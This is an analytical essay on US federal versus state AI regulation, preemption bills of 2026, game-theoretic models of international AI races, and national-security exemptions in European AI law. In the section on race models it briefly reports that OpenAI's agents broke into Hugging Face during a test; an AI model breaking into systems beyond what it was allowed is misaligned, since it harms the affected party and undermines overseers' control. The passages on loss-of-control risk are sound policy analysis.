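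On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to achieve some of the same results by executive order. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave instructions to several parts of the government:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and deny the states concerned some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme.
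- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

Trump also told advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI. State laws on catastrophic risk were not among the exceptions.

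A president cannot repeal a state law. David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that courts presume a state law survives unless Congress has clearly decided otherwise, and that Congress had not done so here. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. One of its suggested arguments, that state AI laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce, is harder to win after the 2023 pork ruling.

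The main test was Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, which had not yet taken effect. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had already asked legislators to revise the act when he signed it in 2024.

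In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling.

Trump's order did not stop states from regulating frontier developers. New York and Illinois both completed their frontier laws after he signed it. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants may have discouraged weaker or poorer states, but this would be hard to detect because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

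### The bills of 2026

The administration still needed Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws but keep some state powers over consumer protection (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

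The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, was the first serious attempt at a bargain. Frontier developers would have to report incidents to the federal government. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. In exchange, states would lose the power to make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

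The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before making it available, including setting its training objectives, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and rules on what happens after a model is deployed.

Accounts differ on which state laws the draft bill would displace. Trahan's office said that it would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such state laws, which seems inconsistent with its text.

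Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to go further than Trahan's list. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent. But courts interpreting similar clauses have looked at what a state law does as well as how its drafters describe it, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 meat case. A state law on children's chatbots might therefore be preempted if the only realistic way to obey it were to retrain the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

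Bullock called the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had yet proposed, but concluded that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. He worried mainly that it would block laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the technology will probably be more dangerous. California's SB 27 is already an example of such a law. Its limit on computing power for frontier research would regulate development, so the June draft would have blocked it.

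Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ban in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," Trahan's summary named existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. Nat Purser, whose comment appears on Capitol Releases, had worried about the June draft but welcomed the narrower version. The bill would probably have let California limit computing power under SB 27. It would have been more likely to block the evaluators that the state would assign under AB 1, because they resemble outside auditors.

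*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would override state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell which state laws the bill would override. The senators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

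By December the leading proposals had shifted towards a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. On 19 November Trahan proposed what she called "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had probably made it harder to pass a ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules, though Trump could still veto a floor.

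Even if a national law sets only a floor, somebody has to decide whether it or a state's law is more protective. This is easy if one law gives a company 72 hours to report an incident and the other gives it 15 days, but harder if the law with the shorter deadline covers fewer incidents. The June draft was hard to compare with the state laws because it required companies to report incidents even without actual harm, but left out deception by a model, which the state laws include.

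### The case for one national rule

The most common argument for a single rule is that state laws impose conflicting duties. In his order, Trump complained of "50 discordant" standards. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by lawyers at the firm Wiley, says more specifically that New York's 72-hour deadline creates a standard distinct from California's 15-day one.

The California, New York and Illinois laws impose different duties, but there is no obvious case in which a frontier developer must break one to obey another. A company that reports every qualifying incident within 72 hours meets both reporting deadlines, except in emergencies, when it must report sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states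 have essentially created a national framework without Congress.

State and federal rules could conflict. For example, part of the federal review of frontier models is classified, while California's SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53 avoids a conflict by letting developers remove passages for national security reasons. A state law without such an exception could force a company to violate either state or federal rules.

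Following several laws costs companies money even when the laws don't conflict, but the order contains no estimate of how much. Trump argued in the order that the patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. This is a weak argument against the frontier laws, because most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against laws like Colorado's original act, which could apply to a small company selling hiring software in a dozen states.

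Bullock's argument from expertise is more persuasive. Illinois's law gives its officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, so they must rely on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards". The companies choose and pay their auditors, who may compete for their business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, forbid conflicts of interest, and set minimum requirements. Bullock also points out that xAI meets California's requirements with a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for such documents.

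Bullock argues that Congress should begin building this expertise before an emergency, because an agency cannot hire and train a competent staff in a few days. But federal expertise helps only if officials want to use it, and he notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock's argument supports having a federal regulator, but it does not show that Congress must stop the states from having regulators too, and he himself opposed the broad ban in the June draft.

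Supporters of a single national rule also appeal to foreign policy. The June draft described AI development as a matter of "international competitiveness" that requires uniform federal oversight. A president negotiating with China about AI would want to speak for the whole country. But Congress could override any state law that stood in the way of a particular agreement, so it does not need to override other state laws in advance.

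Another argument is political, and it may matter more than the rest. Obernolte had long wanted to preempt state AI laws, and Bullock thinks he accepted substantial federal regulation in exchange. If Republicans will vote for a strong federal law only when it limits the states, even supporters of state laws might reasonably accept a narrow ceiling. Whether they should depends on how strong the federal rules are and how much state power they would lose. The July bill limited the states far less than the June draft did.

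### The case for keeping state rules

Supporters of state laws say that states can try out ideas before the whole country adopts them, and some states have already done so. Parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Bullock. Illinois required outside audits before Congress had voted on any, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that Virginia has ordered a study of licensing independent auditors. But so far states have provided more draft language than evidence of how well the rules work, and a rule against very rare disasters may never produce enough data to compare states.

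States can also act when Congress stalls. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades. Three states enacted frontier laws in about ten months, while Congress enacted none. Carson objected that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. If Congress passed a ceiling and then did nothing for years, the country would be stuck with rules based on what legislators understood about AI in 2026. Even a three-year ceiling would last for several generations of models.

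When Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation, according to the Daily Herald. Companies also lobby state governments, as they did over SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final Illinois bill, so its passage does not clearly show a state overcoming industry opposition.

The advantage of state power is that even if a company persuades one legislature or one president, it still has to deal with dozens of attorneys general, most of whom answer to voters and not to the president. A federal ceiling that left general consumer law alone, as the June draft did, would have allowed California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in but stopped a state from writing a better reporting rule after learning what had gone wrong.

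### Dividing the work by subject

Several proposals would give each level of government the subjects it handles best. Beier would put the federal government in charge of national security, cybersecurity, and the prevention of biological and chemical weapons. States would keep their authority over data centres, because their utility commissions have decades of experience with electricity and water. They would also keep ordinary fraud and negligence law, which compensates victims without setting technical standards. Beier considers laws such as SB 53 good temporary measures that a similar federal law could later replace.

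The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's order, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Bullock wants Congress to proceed issue by issue, displacing state law only where Congress has written a real substitute.

Data centres are the easiest case, since one in Virginia uses that state's power grid and water. Dividing authority over models is harder. The June draft tried to separate development from deployment, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws cover both. A state that requires chatbots to stop encouraging children to harm themselves is regulating a product in use, but the developer may have to change how it trains the model. The same training may make the model less likely to help a terrorist, which Beier would treat as a federal matter.

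Legislators could divide the tasks instead. Federal experts could test models for dangers that require classified knowledge, and states could help enforce the resulting standards, receive copies of incident reports, and compensate victims through their courts. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included much of this but would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November version would let them add stricter ones. A state could then require companies to report near misses that Congress had overlooked, so state and federal regulators would be less likely to miss the same incidents.

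## Why competition between countries weakens national rules

Even when state and federal rules fit together well, only one country's courts and officials can enforce them. People can use AI products from abroad, and accidents and misuse can do damage across borders. A country's rules may therefore fail to protect even its own residents, as Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

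Competition between countries is a worse problem because it gives governments a reason to weaken rules that work. Ho and colleagues thought the geopolitical benefits of AI might make governments less willing to regulate it, and noted that opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness.

### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Whether a shared rule survives without enforcement depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. In a *coordination problem*, nobody gains. Drivers keep to the same side of the road even when no police are watching, because a driver who switched sides alone would crash. Some AI standards are like this. If regulators in two countries want incident reports in different formats, agreeing on one format saves everyone work, and afterwards nobody has a reason to switch back.

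In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by cutting its safeguards whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept them. Suppose two firms choose between care and speed and earn these profits, with firm A's first:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore chooses speed in either case. B reasons the same way, so each earns 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful.

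A government with authority over both firms can solve this by fining any firm that moves fast. With a fine of 1.5, a fast firm earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, so each firm earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does. Any fine above 1 has this effect. Both firms then choose to be careful, so neither pays the fine, and each earns more than it did without the rule. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

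If firm B is abroad, where nobody fines it, B chooses speed and earns 4, while A stays careful to avoid the fine and earns 1. If A's government drops the fine, A speeds up too and earns 2. This doubles A's profit but returns both firms to the outcome they had before any fine. The foreign government faces the same temptation if it considers a fine. The two governments are now in the same dilemma the firms were in, and no authority above them can fine either one.

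Emery-Xu and colleagues expect competition over AI to look more like this than like choosing a side of the road. Nearly all current AI relies on deep learning, so commercial advances spread quickly to military technology, and a government could turn AI-driven economic growth into power. Competition does less to weaken rules on how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, the French still have their privacy. But a French limit on developing dangerous models does not protect anyone from dangerous models developed in America.

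### Models of a technology race

In the example, each firm has only two options, and the worst outcome is a low profit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each side choose how careful to be and adds the possibility of a disaster. It appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models build on it.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. It has three other main variables:

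- **Capability, *c*.** Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and *µ*. A larger *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
- **Safety, *s*.** Each team chooses a level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- **Enmity, *e*.** This runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all.

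A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to fail. In equilibrium, these two effects balance. If nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or total safety if that number is above 1. Two bitter enemies with *µ* = 1 therefore choose a safety level of one half. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
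|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger is lower when competitors are less hostile to each other and, in most cases, when there are fewer of them. Surprisingly, it is lowest when teams don't know how close they are to their rivals, because two teams that discover they are nearly level will both cut safeguards to get ahead.

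The paper does not include a regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the home country leads by 0.3. Without any rule, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. If the home government requires total safety, the foreign team can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls to about 30%, but the home country loses the race, and its expected payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.35. With a lead of 0.4, the same rule raises the chance of disaster from 20% to about 40%, because a rival that is further behind must give up more safety to win. A one-sided rule can therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, and in both of these cases the country that adopts it loses the race.

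All of this depends on the assumption that a team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. The model also assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this second assumption with an element of luck. If one country's performance (*c* − *s*) exceeds the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

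1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. With an advantage of 0.5, a country wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins.

Luck also changes the finding about information. Two countries that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and race harder, or that they are far apart and relax. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. This matters for disclosure laws because foreign rivals, as well as regulators, learn from the disclosures how far a company has got.

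They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each side then chooses less safety, because its caution holds back only itself and it controls only part of the danger. AI seems to be such a race, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and any other developer could have a similar accident.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a country would deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, two countries gain knowledge over time, and each can deploy now or wait. The main variables are enmity, how much each country knows, and how dangerous the most powerful version of the technology is. If enmity is moderate or the lagging country is weak, the lagging country holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the lagging country is nearly as capable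 as the leader, it gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up, because it can then compete without taking such a large risk. This result holds only if the lagging country can still win by deploying first.

The same model shows how safety research can backfire. Suppose a new weapon has a 20% chance of causing a shared disaster, and neither country dares to use it. If researchers reduce the chance to 10%, both may decide to deploy it, and the overall risk goes up.

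In some races, each firm would keep its safeguards if it trusted the other to do the same, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. This would be true of the two firms in the earlier example if a possible catastrophe lowered each firm's payoff by 1.5 on average whenever at least one of them was fast. A lone fast firm would then earn 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by staying careful alongside a careful rival. Against a fast rival, a firm would still do better by being fast, earning 0.5 instead of −0.5.

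*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant fields. Its model includes the gap between two countries, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the harm from losing control of it. If governments think this harm would be small, both race. If they think it would be large enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they may face a problem of trust, or the leader may pause while the country behind it races. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers, but the main point that a government's beliefs about the danger can change which game it is playing does not depend on the exact figure. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated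 with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. An unsafe choice paid more than a safe one and moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make players noticeably more careful, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of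 the analysis. The experiment gives the models only modest support, partly because players were risking their own winnings rather than a disaster for everyone.

### What safeguards cost

The models assume that care slows a developer down but do not measure by how much. *To regulate or not* (2019), for instance, sets the speed of safe developers at 1 and that of unsafe developers higher.

Safeguards surely vary a great deal in how much they slow AI development. A company can write a transparency report while its researchers work on the next model. Testing may delay a release by weeks without delaying research. A cap on computing power, like the one California's SB 27 would allow, slows research directly. Some safeguards even help a country compete. Strong security may inconvenience a company's staff, but it helps stop foreign governments from stealing the company's models. Training models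 on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT useful enough to become popular.

Leading developers seem to think that serious caution would put them at a disadvantage. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down together and said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the idea (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

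David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that developers had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, but in the example above, firm A earns 1 if it alone chooses care, while its rival earns 4. Liability works like the fine in that example, but only if courts can make the developer pay enough.

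Competition with other countries is a much stronger argument against limiting the speed of AI development than against requiring disclosure, because a foreign competitor gains almost nothing when an American company has to publish a safety framework.

### Whether rules leave a country behind

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe European AI as a distant third behind American and Chinese AI. They say it would be wrong to blame this gap on Europe's approach to regulation, though Europe is the usual example of a region that regulated AI and fell behind. They add that national standards could make it harder for European companies to catch up. Mistral, a French developer, made a similar argument when it lobbied the EU to relax its rules on general-purpose models.

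The timing supports their caution about cause and effect. Europe was already far behind before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. It also has less venture capital and more expensive electricity than the United States. Older rules, such as those on privacy, may have played some part, but nobody can know how Europe would have done over the past decade without them.

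China is a partial counterexample, since its developers have stayed competitive despite official checks before release. But those checks do not limit research, so China's experience does not show what would happen to a country that did limit it.

American limits might slow China as well. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports the argument that Chinese progress depends closely on the pace of American progress. This is plausible, because a follower can copy the leader's published methods and train its own models on the output of the leader's models. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy. But American limits would slow China most while it is clearly behind, because a follower that has nearly caught up can do its own research and overtake a leader that has stopped.

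### The Brussels and California effects

A country with a large market can sometimes get foreign companies to follow its rules without a treaty. The political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect*, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cleaner cars, and other states adopted the same limits. The law professor Anu Bradford later described a *Brussels effect*, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe would cost more. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023.

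In the example of the two firms, losing access to a market works like a fine. If the home government bars a fast foreign firm, and the firm would lose more than 1 by being shut out, care becomes the firm's better choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example from aviation, where the United States and other countries refuse entry to airlines that do not meet their safety standards. An airline that flies to New York has to comply or give up the route.

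One market's rules are more likely to spread to others when companies can't easily make a separate product for that market. When EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone, Apple at first did so only in the EU. AI companies can likewise vary filters, labels and features by market. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be far more expensive, so rules on how developers train, test and secure a model should spread more widely than rules on what a chatbot may say. If a company tests a model for its ability to help make biological weapons because the EU requires it, customers in Brazil benefit too.

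A company can also stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A Chinese developer with few European customers would lose even less by staying out, and a military laboratory would lose no sales because it has no customers. The Brussels effect is therefore strongest on companies that want to sell widely and weakest on governments that want AI for power, because they value military advantage more than access to European consumers.

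Laws can also spread because legislators copy them, as New York and Illinois copied much of California's SB 53. Foreign legislators will do the same only if they share California's concerns, whether or not their companies want anything from the state.

### What a lead is good for

Some people who worry about AI still want their country to stay ahead so that it has time to be careful. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Semafor reported that the essay discussed controls on chip exports to China, safety research and transparency rules. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this view. When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between competitors, so a larger lead allows more caution.

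A company with domestic rivals can use little of its country's lead for safety work. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, but the leading American company is only one month ahead of the next. That company can spend one month on extra safety work before a domestic rival passes it. If a national rule makes all American developers take the same precautions, they can spend several months on them and still be ahead of China. A national rule can therefore help a country use its lead for safety, even though competition with China is usually an argument against such rules.

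Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a long lead can also provoke a bitter, capable rival into a gamble it would avoid in a closer race. And the leading government has to be willing to give up some of its lead to be more careful. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI and added, "frankly I want to keep it that way". He gave this as a reason not to slow down, but under the theory the leader should slow down.

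### The argument that China will win

Opponents of limits on AI often say that such limits would benefit China. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute replied that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.). The think tank pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

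American leaders made the same argument after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States needed some guardrails but that losing its edge over China would threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Trump later told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

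These statements fit the theory of a race to the bottom, but fear of China may not be the only cause. Trump also called the warnings a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world. A president who believes that has little reason to slow down, even without a foreign rival. Sacks objected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. It is hard to know how much American policy would change if China stopped developing AI.

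The government has also accepted some delay when it saw a specific danger. Garekar reports that the June export directive against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lasted a couple of weeks and was motivated by fear that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The restriction hurt a leading American developer in the middle of the race, but it was brief, and the fear was partly about what foreigners could do with the models. It is therefore weak evidence that the government would accept a longer pause for everyone's safety.

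Governments can also misjudge their rivals. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a similar fear could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. That risk would be unnecessary if they had overestimated their rival.

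The "China will win" argument also assumes that China will race whatever the United States does. Recent diplomacy suggests that neither government is sure of this. In late September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Such talks can do little in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating even if it trusts the other. They are more useful if both governments fear a catastrophe and each would hold back if it expected the other to.

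BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

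## Why governments' own AI work falls outside the rules

A government that fears a foreign rival may regulate its AI companies lightly. It has even more reason to spare its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, and most new AI laws exempt them in a sentence or two. Such exemptions predate AI laws. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention bans on biological and chemical weapons research that make an exception for national governments developing countermeasures. The exception is reasonable because nobody can make a vaccine against a germ without studying it, but it also allows the government to keep a germ that could be used as a weapon.

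The argument that domestic rules do little about government risk has four premises:

1. A rule restrains only those whom an enforcer can inspect and punish.
2. Defence and intelligence agencies work in secret, so few people can inspect them.
3. Anyone who might punish them either belongs to the same government or works for a state that has no power over it.
4. Rivalry with other countries gives a government a motive to exempt itself.

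A fine deters a company when *p × F > G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. This rarely holds for a defence ministry. Secrecy lowers *p*, and rivalry raises *G*. *F* would have little effect, because a fine that the US Treasury collected from the Pentagon would only move taxpayers' money from one federal account to another.

### How well the premises hold up

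People often obey rules that nobody enforces, but such restraint is least reliable for the weapons a government most wants. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, although no treaty required it and no inspector could have checked. But the United States already had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers thought germs had little military value. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and went on to build Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme.

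Secrecy is also only partial. Legislators, judges and inspectors with security clearances can look at secret programmes, and a data centre big enough to train a leading model is visible in satellite photographs, though these do not show what the model is for. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that cyber weapons depend on secrecy more than other weapons do. An enemy who learns which software flaws a cyber weapon exploits can fix them, whereas bombs still work after an enemy has counted them.

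People cleared to know about a secret programme can also fail to stop it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. A secret court, which heard only from the government, approved the collection from 2006, and the congressional intelligence committees knew of it. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the court's order. Two years later, a federal appeals court heard both sides in public and ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

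The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a legislature can give outsiders power over the government. In 1992 Congress let states fine federal agencies, including the armed forces, for breaking hazardous waste laws, and Washington State has since fined the Energy Department. Congress could do the same for AI. But waste law lets the president exempt a federal site when the country's "paramount interest" requires it. In the 1990s, workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base in Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste that they said had made them ill. President Clinton exempted the base from disclosing information about its waste, and the courts dismissed the case because a trial would have exposed secrets.

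Rivalry with other countries is only one of several motives for an exemption. No foreign threat explains why the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helps to fund. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Chinese government bodies published principles for ethical and transparent AI while the government used AI to watch its own people. Rivals can also agree on limits, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted to hand the decision to a machine.

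Governments exempt themselves from AI rules for convenience and control as well as security, but legislators find security the hardest reason to vote against. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* reports that the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, called Europe "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China. An official in that position is unlikely to ask for new limits on military AI.

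### The European exemptions

The EU AI Act regulates public bodies as well as companies, but it does not cover their defence work. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves each member country's powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers a private company building a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself.

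The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same face recognition system to an army and a police force, it must comply with the act. If an army lends the police a system it bought for war, the act covers what the police do with it. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* therefore describes the exemption as narrow. However, according to the same page, the duties for a long list of high-risk uses, including many police uses, start only on 2 December 2027.

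In ECNL (2022), a group that works on non-profit law complained that the draft act did not settle whether it would cover systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell only to armies. The final text excludes them. ECNL also asked about peacekeeping and conflict prevention, which need not involve lethal force. The final text probably excludes those too when soldiers carry them out, since it refers to military purposes in general.

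How far the act restricts governments depends largely on who may call a purpose "national security". The act lets police use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, and normally only with approval from a judge or an independent authority. An intelligence agency that says it is protecting national security doesn't need that approval under the act, although other laws may require it. An interior ministry could buy cameras to look for terrorists and then use them to look for burglars. The act would cover the second use, but outsiders might never learn of it.

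*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, argues that legislators contradicted earlier EU case law when they adopted this exception late in the negotiations. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, at least when it makes telecoms companies hand over data. The court could therefore narrow the exception. The essay also warns of practical problems, because national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart.

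The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, took a more promising approach. The treaty in Council of Europe (2024) puts governments first. Each country that joins must apply its principles to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting for them, and has more choice about how to deal with other companies. But Article 3 then leaves out most of what this section is about:

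- Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions.
- The treaty does not cover national defence at all.
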